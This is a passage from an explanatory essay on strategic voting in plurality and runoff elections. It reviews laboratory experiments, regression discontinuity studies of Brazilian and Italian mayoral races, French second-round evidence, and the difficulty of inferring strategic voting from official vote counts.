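The participant does not need to know which tie is most likely. If D leads while B and C compete for second place, a vote for C helps C reach the runoff instead of B. If B leads while C and D compete for second place, the best vote is also for C. If C leads, C will win the election whoever comes second. A vote for B is better only when B is close to an outright win.

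Few participants voted this way. Blais and colleagues identified the cases in which following the strict calculation meant casting a different ballot from the sincere one. Moderates, at positions 4 to 7 and 13 to 16, followed the calculation in only 17 of 91 such cases (19 per cent). Extremists, at the ends of the line, followed it in 32 of 43 (74 per cent).

These samples are small. Treating each vote as independent gives margins of error of about 8 points for the moderates and 13 for the extremists, but the true margins are wider because the same person could appear up to four times. Only about 70 people in the whole experiment held position 7 or 13 during the two-round elections. Still, a gap of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance. Centrists followed the calculation in seven of 13 cases, too few to support a conclusion.

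Blais and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the reasoning. An extremist only has to notice that their favourite is doing badly, whereas the participant at position 7 has to abandon a favourite who is doing well, and can see why only by working out who would win each possible runoff.

Their evidence from other voting rules fits this explanation. Under approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, the best strategy is fairly simple, and it correctly predicted 87 per cent of decisions. Participants mostly ranked the candidates sincerely under the single transferable vote, where people rank candidates and the count eliminates them one by one. The best strategy under that rule is so complicated that the researchers did not try to compute it.

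But difficulty may not be the only explanation. Under plurality, where the reasoning is easy, moderates followed the calculation in only 79 of 147 cases (54 per cent), while extremists did so in 392 of 439 (89 per cent, though the article prints 80). Moderates may have been unwilling to give up a candidate they liked a lot.

They also had little money at stake. A participant at position 7 who was certain of deciding between the two kinds of runoff would gain one euro, and only if the researchers drew that election for payment. With eight elections in a session, the average gain was about 12 cents. Some participants may have been able to do the calculation but not found it worth the effort. Risk aversion cannot explain their choice, since C offered a certain 17 euros and a runoff between B and D was a gamble.

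### Which kinds of reasoning people manage

Three of the same researchers later ran an experiment in which the candidates' positions called for different kinds of strategic reasoning. In one version, 21 voters occupied the positions from 0 to 20, one at each, and three candidates stood at 4, 11 and 13. If everyone voted sincerely, the candidate at 11 would come third with about 4.5 votes, even though that candidate could beat either of the others in a runoff. The candidate at 13 would narrowly lead the first round and beat the candidate at 4 in the second.

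Suppose the candidate at 13 is sure to reach the runoff. A voter at position 3 should then switch from the candidate at 4 to the one at 11, the only one who can beat the candidate at 13. A voter at position 18 should vote for the candidate at 4, at the far end of the line, to give the candidate at 13 an easy opponent, which is called a pushover vote. Other situations are simpler, such as when one more vote would give an acceptable candidate an outright win.

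Participants followed the simple reasoning, particularly when a candidate had a serious chance of winning outright. They seldom worked backwards from the second round, which both the move from 4 to 11 and the pushover vote require. Surveys in France and Brazil also found little sign of pushover voting, but those voters may have hidden it or had no good opportunity for it. In the laboratory, the researchers created the opportunities, and participants had no reason to be embarrassed about using them.

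*Strategic Vote Choice in One-round and Two-round Elections* had participants vote four times under each rule and found that strategic considerations were almost as important with two rounds as with one. The model behind this result requires only that people respond to a candidate's value to them and to that candidate's chances. Someone who votes for their favorite of the top three candidates does both without comparing two possible runoffs, so the result doesn't show that participants made that comparison.

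### How the rule of thumb hurts the centrist

A shortcut that does not hurt the voter who uses it can still affect who wins. Van der Straeten and colleagues used the same 23 sessions to examine whether a runoff helps the Condorcet winner, candidate C. C won 49 per cent of the plurality elections and 58 per cent of the two-round ones, though Blais and colleagues report 54 per cent for the latter. With only 92 elections under each rule, neither two-round figure is clearly different from the plurality figure.

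The small difference is the net result of two larger, opposing effects. Van der Straeten and colleagues took the votes cast under plurality and worked out who would have won if the top two had gone to a runoff. C would have won 71 per cent of the time, 22 points more than under plurality, since C had only to reach second place. In the actual two-round elections, C won 13 points less often than that, because people voted differently when they knew there would be a runoff.

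Under the top-three rule, supporters of A move to B and supporters of E move to D. C gains no votes from either group and tends to finish third. Under plurality, voters concentrate on two candidates. If D is not one of them, voters on the right have to choose between B and C, and they choose C. A centrist can therefore do worse when three candidates seem viable than when two do, even though every centrist supporter stays loyal. In Bouton and Gratton's model, by contrast, the centrist loses because its own supporters leave.

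### A divided majority

Bouton and colleagues tested races in which a majority ranks R last but is split between M and L. In their experiment, at New York University in 2017 and 2018, the same 12 people voted together 60 times. Before each election, the computer randomly drew new preferences for every participant. In the baseline version, each participant had a 34% chance of supporting M, a 22% chance of supporting L and a 44% chance of supporting R. Supporters of M and L earned 11 dollars if their favourite won, 8 if the other of the two won and 1 if R won. R's supporters earned 11 dollars if R won and 1 otherwise.

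Each group voted under either plurality or a runoff system, but not both, so nobody carried habits from one rule to the other. If no candidate won a majority in the first round, the computer decided the second using odds that everyone knew in advance. In the baseline, candidate M or L would beat R 76 per cent of the time. Setting the odds let the researchers control the risk of an upset, on which the theory of two-candidate equilibria depends.

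M's and R's supporters nearly always voted for their favourites under both rules, so the interesting choice was the one facing L's supporters.

| Version | Balls for M, L and R | Chance that M or L beats R in a runoff | L's supporters voting for L, plurality | L's supporters voting for L, runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34, 22, 44 | 76% | 24% | 40% |
| Majority less evenly split | 43, 13, 44 | 76% | 28% | 29% |
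| Smaller minority | 37, 24, 39 | 86% | 33% | 54% |
| Almost no risk of an upset | 34, 22, 44 | 99% | not run | 67% |

In the baseline, everybody voting sincerely is an equilibrium with a runoff but not under plurality. Yet under both rules, most of candidate L's supporters voted for another candidate, and increasingly so over time. With a runoff, the share of their votes that were sincere fell from 54 per cent in the first ten elections to 27 per cent in the last ten. In 2019 Bouton and colleagues concluded that coordination was similar under the two rules.

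The published version, *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2022), is more cautious. It still reports strong coordination under both rules but adds that in some cases coordination was stronger under plurality, which fits the table better. Runoffs made L's supporters noticeably more likely to vote sincerely in two of the three comparisons, but made no difference when L was so weak that sincere voting was not an equilibrium under either rule.

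The size of the baseline difference is unclear. Hausladen, Hu and Levin (2024), in *Replicating "Run-off elections in the laboratory"*, reproduced the published tables from the original data and estimate the difference at 16.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.6. The true effect could plausibly be between slightly below zero and 35 points. Because the 12 members of a group influence one another, the comparison has only 11 independent observations (six groups with a runoff and five without), despite the thousands of votes cast. In the six runoff groups, the share of sincere votes by L's supporters ranged from 20 to 62 per cent.

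### Was the coordination irrational?

In the version with almost no risk of an upset, R would lose 99 per cent of runoffs, so L's supporters could vote for L and rely on the second round to defeat R. Sincere voting was their best choice as long as at least about 18 per cent of the votes cast by L's other supporters were sincere, and the share was well above that in every group. Even so, nearly a third of their votes went to M. In the later elections, 13 per cent of participants voted for M every time they were assigned to support L.

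Bouton and colleagues think this suggests that some people misunderstand the first round. These participants may have thought that the majority had to unite behind M to keep R from winning at once, as it would under plurality. But R needed seven of the 12 votes to win outright, however the other votes were divided. With fewer than seven votes for R, there would be a runoff even if the majority split.

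The mistake seems real, but it cost participants little. The researchers paid them for three of the 60 elections, so each election had a one in twenty chance of counting. A supporter of L who put L in the runoff instead of M could hope to gain about three dollars if the election counted, or 15 cents on average. A person who had decided early that M was the safe choice therefore had little reason to reconsider. The baseline is weaker evidence of irrationality, because by the end so many of L's supporters had abandoned L that joining them was usually the right response.

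In the second half of the baseline runoff sessions, 24 per cent of participants always voted for M when assigned to L, 8 per cent always voted for L, and the rest did some of each. Groups with several members who always chose M tended to unite behind M, so whether a group of 12 did so depended partly on who happened to be in it.

### Why another experiment favoured runoffs

In the experiment by Bouton and colleagues, R, the minority's candidate, won about a third of the time under both plurality and runoff rules. By contrast, in the experiment reported in Morton and Rietz's *Majority Requirements and Minority Representation* (2007), R won 38 of 48 elections under plurality and 9 of 48 with a runoff. Each group in that experiment had 14 voters. Six supported R, and eight preferred either of the majority's two candidates to R.

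The gap comes mostly from the plurality elections, because a runoff can do little for a majority that has already settled on a candidate. Morton and Rietz gave the majority almost nothing to coordinate on. Their payment scheme was symmetric between M and L, and they reshuffled the groups, the candidates' names and the order of the names on the ballot for each election. M's and L's supporters could not tell which group should give in, so they split and lost. In the experiment by Bouton and colleagues, M was always expected to have more supporters than L, and the same people had up to 60 elections in which to notice this. Bouton and colleagues chose fixed groups partly to help participants learn to coordinate.

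The second rounds also differed. Morton and Rietz held real runoffs with the same 14 people, where the majority had eight votes to R's six. R won only three runoffs. R's other six victories came in the first round and required mistakes by the majority, since six supporters could not outvote eight people voting for M or L. Bouton and colleagues gave R a 24 per cent chance of winning each baseline runoff. They also drew preferences at random, so R had at least seven supporters in about 24 per cent of elections, and the other voters could not have stopped R in those.

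Morton and Rietz also found that the majority was less likely to unite in the first round when a second would follow, as Duverger expected. Over time R's supporters stopped turning out, which made the runoff look even better for the majority. But the evidence for each rule comes from one session of 28 students, so the two sets of 48 elections are much less independent than they look. Still, an unusual group of students would have difficulty accounting for a fall from 38 victories to 9.

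A runoff therefore protects a majority best when its members cannot agree in advance, and matters less when they can use polls or past results to decide whom to support. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the lack of a shared history and how much from the risk of an upset.

### From 21 voters to 20 million

The amount of switching in these experiments is almost no guide to how much to expect in a national election. Blais and colleagues designed their experiment so that 8 of every 21 participants, nearly two-fifths, had a hopeless candidate (A or E) as their favourite. In the British and Canadian surveys the figure was 10 to 15 per cent. Voters also gain little from switching if they like one candidate and care little about the rest. Blais and colleagues add that many real voters may be like this, whereas their participants had a clear order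 of preference among all five candidates.

Participants' votes also changed with practice. Sincere voting correctly predicted 74 per cent of votes in the first two-round election and 55 per cent in the fourth, a few minutes later. French voters resemble participants in the first election in lacking recent practice, since they wait five years between presidential elections and then face different candidates. But they see months of polls beforehand, while the participants saw none before their first vote. In having information about other voters, they are more like participants in the fourth election.

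A single ballot was also far more likely to change the result than in a real election. In a group of 12 or 21, ties are common enough for a participant to remember one. The experiments almost entirely exclude duty, party loyalty and the wish to send a message, so they are a good test of whether people can work out the best ballot but not of whether they would want to cast it.

Their results about reasoning should apply better to real elections. If students who know every voter's position, see the exact result of the last election and have money at stake still vote for B from position 7, few voters in a national election are likely to work backwards from the runoff on their own. But the researchers banned communication, so laboratory participants had to work alone. In a real campaign, a pollster can publish the runoff figures, and a party leader can tell supporters that only one candidate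 would beat R. Voters then only have to decide whether to believe them, which is much easier than the task Blais and colleagues set.

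## What election results show without asking voters

Election law sometimes accidentally creates nearly the same conditions as a laboratory experiment that changes the voting rule while keeping voters' preferences fixed. Brazilian cities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a runoff for mayor if nobody wins a majority, while smaller cities elect their mayor in a single round. Voters in cities just above and just below this threshold should want much the same things from a mayor, so if votes are concentrated on fewer candidates just below it, the voting rule is the likely reason.

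This is a regression discontinuity. It compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, which have different voting rules but are otherwise much alike. If supporters of third-placed candidates desert them more often under plurality, the top two candidates should have a larger combined vote share just below 200,000 voters than just above it. Researchers can check this from official results, without asking voters whom they prefer.

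### Brazilian cities and Italian towns

Fujiwara (2011), in *Essays on the political economy of local Brazilian governments*, applied this test to mayoral races. Under the single-round rule, voters deserted third-placed candidates for the top two, as Duverger would have expected. Bouton and colleagues, reviewing the evidence, describe the runoff's effect on the top two's vote share as strongly negative. The effect was larger in close elections, which fits strategic voting, because a vote for one of the two leaders is more likely to decide the winner when they are nearly level. But elections are close partly because of desertion, since a runner-up who attracts the third candidate's supporters catches up with the leader.

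The voting rule can also affect who stands, which could produce the same pattern without any strategic voting. Suppose three candidates in a single-round city get 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote. If a runoff system draws in a fourth candidate who takes a tenth of each rival's votes, the top two candidates' combined share falls from 80 to 72 per cent, even though voters are no more or less willing to abandon their favourite. *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and duverger's law*, the journal version of Fujiwara's study, reports that differences in the number of candidates and their party affiliation cannot explain the Brazilian result.

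*Moderating Political Extremism* (Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini, 2016) points to a weakness in that defence. Fujiwara's estimates of the effect on the number of candidates were positive in every version of the analysis, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Few Brazilian cities are close to the cut-off, and Fujiwara acknowledged that this sample was too small to completely rule out strategic entry or withdrawal.

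Italy has many more towns near its population cut-off. Since 1993, towns below 15,000 inhabitants have elected their mayors in a single round, and larger ones have used a runoff. Bordignon and colleagues studied 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns with 10,000 to 20,000 inhabitants. At the cut-off, the runoff added about 1.1 candidates, an increase of 29 per cent.

The rule very probably caused this increase. Before the 1993 reform, the number of party lists did not jump at 15,000 inhabitants. The number of candidates rose by 27 per cent in 33 towns that grew past that threshold between two censuses, and fell by 34 per cent in nine towns that shrank below it.

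Bordignon and colleagues then repeated Fujiwara's test, looking separately at races with exactly three candidates and races with more. The top two candidates did no better in single-round towns than in runoff towns in either group, though they should have if voters in single-round towns were deserting weak candidates. Bordignon and colleagues concluded that in Italy the rule changed how candidates behaved, but not how voters did.

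Italian parties may have coordinated before voters could. When a small far-left party backs the centre-left's candidate for mayor, its supporters have no candidate of their own to desert. In the half of the sample where Bordignon and colleagues could identify the parties, the Communists were more than twice as likely to run separately from the main centre-left party under a runoff as under the single-round rule.

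This also affects the races that remain. In single-round towns, three-candidate races occur mostly where an alliance failed, perhaps because the parties' supporters dislike each other, which would make them unusually reluctant to switch. Bordignon and colleagues warn that these towns are a selected sample, so their result is weaker evidence against strategic voting than it looks.

Town size may matter too. A Brazilian city of 200,000 voters probably has local polls and television coverage that an Italian town of 15,000 people lacks. Without polls or coverage, supporters of the third candidate may not know that their favourite is third. Neither study measured what voters knew, so this explanation is a guess.

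The Italian result could also mean almost the opposite of what it first suggests, because both studies measure the difference between two rules, not how many voters switch under each. If many voters desert weak candidates under plurality and equally many do so in the first round of a runoff election, the top two candidates' share will be the same under both rules. Bordignon and colleagues note that Bouton's two-candidate equilibria would allow this.

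For the same reason, neither test shows what supporters of a fourth-placed candidate do. In a runoff election the third candidate can still reach second place, so that candidate's supporters often have no reason to switch. Fujiwara's result suggests that voters understand this, so it supports Cox's reply to Duverger's hypothesis as much as the hypothesis itself. A test of whether L's supporters move to M would have to compare the third and fourth candidates' vote shares. Bordignon and colleagues could not do this because their data did not include individual vote shares below third place.

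### French voters who stay with a third candidate

The best French evidence comes from the second rounds of legislative and local elections, so it shows how willing voters are to abandon their favourite candidate rather than how they choose in a first round. To join the top two in the second round, a third candidate needs first-round votes equal to 12.5 per cent of registered voters, or about 22 per cent of the valid vote in the average district.

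Pons and Tricaud compared districts where the third candidate just reached this threshold with those where the third candidate just missed it. Their data cover 7,257 races from eight legislative elections since 1978 and the local elections of 2011 and 2015. Because the threshold is a fixed share of registered voters, the share of actual votes a candidate needs varies with turnout, which makes it hard to manipulate whether a candidate qualifies. Some candidates who qualify withdraw, so the estimates measure the effect of a third candidate who stays in the race.

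| What changes when a third candidate stays in the second round | Points, as a share of registered voters |
|---|---|
| Turnout | +4.0 |
| Blank and spoiled ballots | −3.7 |
| Votes for any candidate | +7.8 |
| Votes for the top two | −6.9 |

Together, the last two changes mean that the third candidate gets the votes of about 14.7 per cent of registered voters. Slightly more than half of these people would otherwise have stayed at home or cast an invalid ballot, because they do not care enough about which of the top two wins. Their vote for the third candidate is therefore not strange.

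The other 6.9 points are harder to reconcile with strategic voting. These people would have voted for one of the top two if the third candidate had not run, so they have a preference between them, but they give up the chance to act on it when the third candidate runs. The top two lost just as much where the first round had shown that the third candidate had little hope of finishing even second. Pons and Tricaud argue that neither poor information nor a plan for future elections can easily explain this, and that many voters simply value supporting their favourite.

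Votes for a third candidate often change the winner. Pons and Tricaud looked at races in which the third candidate had little chance and stood clearly to the left or right of both others. In 19.2 per cent of these, the third candidate's presence caused whichever of the top two was closer in ideology to lose. That candidate would have beaten the eventual winner in a two-way contest, and probably the third candidate too. The rate does not apply to French elections in general.

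Voters in these second rounds know the exact first-round result and will get no later chance to regroup, so the case for switching is about as clear as it can be. But when the third candidate belongs to the same political camp as one of the top two, the parties nearly always agree on a withdrawal. The third candidates who stay are mostly those whose supporters find both alternatives some distance from their own views. Voters like L's supporters, who think M is nearly as good as L, therefore seldom face this choice in France, so these second rounds are not evidence that they would refuse to move to M.

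A candidate near the threshold had the support of about 12.5 per cent of registered voters in the first round, so the 14.7 per cent means that the average third candidate gains support between the rounds. This is only the net change. Some first-round supporters may have left for a stronger candidate while a larger number arrived from candidates no longer on the ballot.

### How a few votes decide who gives way

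Voters and parties who are willing to coordinate still have to choose a candidate. If two left-wing candidates are equally popular, either could withdraw. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, tested whether first-round rank determines which candidate they choose. They used 22,557 French races from 1958 to 2017 to compare candidates who had received almost identical numbers of votes but finished one place apart. Because these candidates are equally popular, any later difference in their outcomes should be due only to their rank.

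| Effect of the higher place, in percentage points | First instead of second | Second instead of third | Third instead of fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the race | +5.6 | +23.5 | +14.6 |
| Chance of winning the seat | +5.8 | +9.9 | +2.2 |
| Vote share, for candidates who stay | at least +1.3 | at least +4.0 | at least +2.5 |
| Chance of winning, for candidates who stay | at least +2.9 | at least +6.9 | at least +3.0 |

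The figures for candidates who stay in the race are minimums, because third-place candidates who stay may be unusually strong or stubborn and so hard to compare with second-place candidates.

A lead of a few votes matters most when it separates second place from third. Much of the effect comes from withdrawals, particularly when the two candidates belong to the same camp and their parties have agreed in advance that the lower-placed one will withdraw. But voters also move towards the higher-placed candidate when both stay in the race. Newspaper coverage does not appear to be the cause. In 76,679 articles published between rounds since 1997, Granzier and colleagues found that higher-placed candidates received neither more nor kinder coverage.

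Not all of this movement is strategic. When only two candidates qualify, strategic voters should vote for whichever they prefer, because no third candidate can profit from a split. Yet finishing first still made a candidate more likely to win. Some voters apparently like to be on the winning side, or take the result as a sign of quality. The same pattern appears in 4,075 races in 19 other countries, where finishing first instead of second raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and finishing second instead of third raised it by 15.8.

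These results also come from second rounds, but they suggest an answer to a first-round problem. When M and L are level, their supporters can use rank to decide which group should switch, even if the lead is meaningless as a measure of support. In the French polls of early December 2026, Philippe was 0.3 points ahead of Glucksmann. If voters treat polls as they treat official results, Philippe could gain from even that lead. Polls are a much weaker signal than an official count, because firms can rank the candidates differently and the order can change the following week.

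### Voting after the first results are out

A more direct test is to show some voters how others have voted and see whether they behave differently. Something close to this happened in Brazil in October 2018. More than half of the electorate had to identify themselves by fingerprint for the first time, and faulty readings caused long queues. Polling stations closed at 5 p.m. local time, but people already in the queue could still vote. At 7 p.m. Brasília time, the electoral court began to publish results. Jair Bolsonaro had 48.8 per cent, just short of an outright win, Fernando Haddad had 26.1 and Ciro Gomes had 12.5.

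Of Brazil's 454,490 voting machines, 8,548 were still open at that point. Adjusted for turnout, time zone, fingerprint faults and voters' age, sex and schooling, Bolsonaro's share on these machines was 5.7 points higher than on the others. Haddad's was 7.4 points lower and Gomes's 2.0 points lower.

Strategic voting explains this pattern badly. Gomes supporters who preferred Bolsonaro to Haddad had a reason to switch to Bolsonaro, since their votes could help end the election in the first round. Haddad's supporters had no such reason, since he was safely second and every vote for him helped to prevent an outright win, but he still lost far more than Gomes.

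The runoff three weeks later is an even clearer check, because voters have no reason to vote strategically when there are only two candidates. About a thousand voting machines stayed open after results began to appear, again with Bolsonaro ahead, and his share on those machines was 11.8 points higher than elsewhere. If the early results caused both differences, voters were joining the winning side.

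The gains may be too large to have come from voters who switched after learning the results. An average machine serves 323 registered voters, of whom about 255 voted in the runoff, so a gain of 11.8 points means that 30 of them changed their vote. Only people still in the queue after 7 p.m. could have known the results. If they were a tenth of the machine's voters, they could not have produced the gain even if all of them switched to Bolsonaro. If they were three-tenths, about two in five would have had to change sides in a bitterly polarised contest.

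So the late machines probably differed from the others in some way that the adjustments missed. Their location does not explain Bolsonaro's gain well. Late machines were more common in the poorer North and North-east, but places with late machines had leaned towards Haddad's party in 2014, which should have reduced Bolsonaro's share. Long queues alone cannot explain the gain either, since it did not appear on machines that closed late but before 7 p.m. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is not a good measure of how many people follow a winner.

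Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had revealed the national result, and later began to vote before it. Granzier and colleagues regard the change in these territories' results as some of the best evidence that people vote for whoever is winning. They add that the new timetable began in all the territories at once, so other changes at that time could have contributed to the shift.

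In the first round of Romania's presidential election on 22 November 2009, the media presented exit polls while people were still voting. The president, Traian Băsescu, took 32.4 per cent of the vote. His main challengers, Mircea Geoană and Crin Antonescu, took 31.2 and 20.0 per cent, so Antonescu missed the runoff. *Voting after Watching* (2012) reports that the gap between the two challengers was twice the average gap in pre-election polls, and attributes this to the exit polls. According to the article, campaigns used the figures to persuade people not to waste their votes, and a large share of the electorate responded.

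A supporter of a trailing candidate has most reason to switch in this situation, because an exit poll leaves less doubt than a poll from the week before. But the evidence of switching is thin. The eleven-point gap was twice what earlier polls showed, but ordinary polling error can produce a miss of five or six points. Antonescu's support may also have fallen in the last days of the campaign. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare votes cast before the exit polls appeared with votes cast afterwards. Romania's national totals combine the two, whereas Brazil's voting machines at least recorded when they closed.

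### Inferring strategy from the front-runner's growth

In principle, researchers could estimate the share of strategic voters from the official vote counts from the two rounds. In Bouton and Gratton's model, the front-runner R gains votes between the rounds only from supporters of the eliminated candidate S who voted for S in the first round but prefer R to the runner-up W. Strategic voters with the same ranking already voted for R in the first round, so R gains fewer votes when there are more of them.

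In the example given earlier, R has 44.3 per cent in the first round and 52 per cent in the runoff. These figures imply that 41 per cent of voters rank R first and another 11 per cent rank S first and R second. Of that 11 per cent, 3.3 points voted for R immediately and 7.7 points waited. The calculation is

growth of R = (1 − strategic share) × share of voters who rank S first and prefer R to W

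R would gain the full 11 points if no voters were strategic, and nothing if all of them were. A gain of 7.7 points is 70 per cent of the full amount, so 30 per cent of voters are strategic, which is the share Bouton and Gratton had assumed.

A researcher looking at a real election would see the 7.7 per cent but not the 11 per cent, which is the share of people with a particular order of preference. If that share were 9 per cent, the same growth would imply that only 14 per cent of voters were strategic. If it were 14 per cent, 45 per cent of voters would be strategic. The researcher has to get the share from a survey, so the method has the same problems with stated rankings that it was supposed to avoid. From the vote counts alone, the model implies only that at least 7.7 per cent of voters were not strategic.

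Changes in turnout can make the calculation wrong even when the ranking is right. Suppose all of S's voters in the example stay at home for the runoff. R gains no votes but still rises from 44.3 per cent to 50.7, because the total is smaller. A researcher who used these percentages would conclude that 42 per cent of voters were strategic, when the true share is 30 per cent. Counting R's votes instead would not help, because R would show no growth and everybody would appear to be strategic.

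Turnout often changes substantially between rounds. In the Italian towns that held a second round, Bordignon and colleagues found that turnout typically fell by about 15 per cent of eligible voters, while about 30 per cent of eligible voters had voted for eliminated candidates. The fall was about as large where few people had voted for eliminated candidates as where many had, so disappointed supporters staying at home do not fully explain it. Some of the front-runner's and runner-up's voters must have dropped out too, and whichever side lost fewer would seem to have gained support.

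Changes of opinion and turnout between rounds can together distort estimates of strategic voting, as Brazil's 2026 election shows. Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round with 47.0 per cent and got 48.2 in the runoff, a gain of 1.2 points. Ipespe's poll between the rounds had suggested that he would gain about 3.6 points from people who had voted for Caiado, Cury and Santos. If 6 per cent of all voters had originally liked a minor candidate best and preferred Bolsonaro to Lula, a gain of 3.6 points would mean that 40 per cent of them voted strategically in the first round, and a gain of 1.2 points would mean that 80 per cent did. The estimate doubles even though nothing that happened after the first round can have changed how people voted in it.

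The poll may have been wrong, but campaigns can also change voters' minds between the rounds, and those changes can easily exceed the few points the method relies on. If the preference for winners that Granzier and colleagues found gives the first-round leader an extra point or two in the second round, it also makes voters look less strategic than they were.

Researchers could try to correct for all this by asking people how they voted in each round. Gheorghiţă's (2011) study of Romania, *Vote Transfers, Thwarted Voters and Newcomers in the 2009 Presidential Runoff*, explains why this is difficult. Post-election surveys usually show higher turnout than the official figures because some people who stayed at home say they voted. Researchers then count these false reports as real votes, and this error matters most when they need to know who voted in each round. The method might work for an election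 with stable turnout, a quiet fortnight between the rounds and interviews with the same people before both, but it fails as a way to identify strategic voting from official results alone.

### What a count cannot show about one voter

Vote totals show only net movement. If L falls by 3 points and M rises by 3, 3 per cent of voters may have moved from L to M, or 10 per cent may have done so while 7 per cent moved the other way. Similarly, a regression discontinuity can show that a runoff changes the average result in cities near the cut-off, but not which residents would have voted differently in a city on the other side of it.

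To infer individual behavior from vote totals, researchers have to assume something about voters' preferences. Kawai and Watanabe, for example, assumed that voters in similar Japanese towns have similar preferences. Even when such an assumption is reasonable, it may not reveal what any particular voter prefers.

Even knowing how every person voted would not show who voted strategically. Suppose L won 60 votes at the last election in a village of 200 voters, and this time all 200 vote for M. Despite the secret ballot, the count reveals how each resident voted. But it would be the same whether L's 60 former supporters switched to keep C out of the runoff, followed a popular local mayor, or decided after five years that they liked M better.
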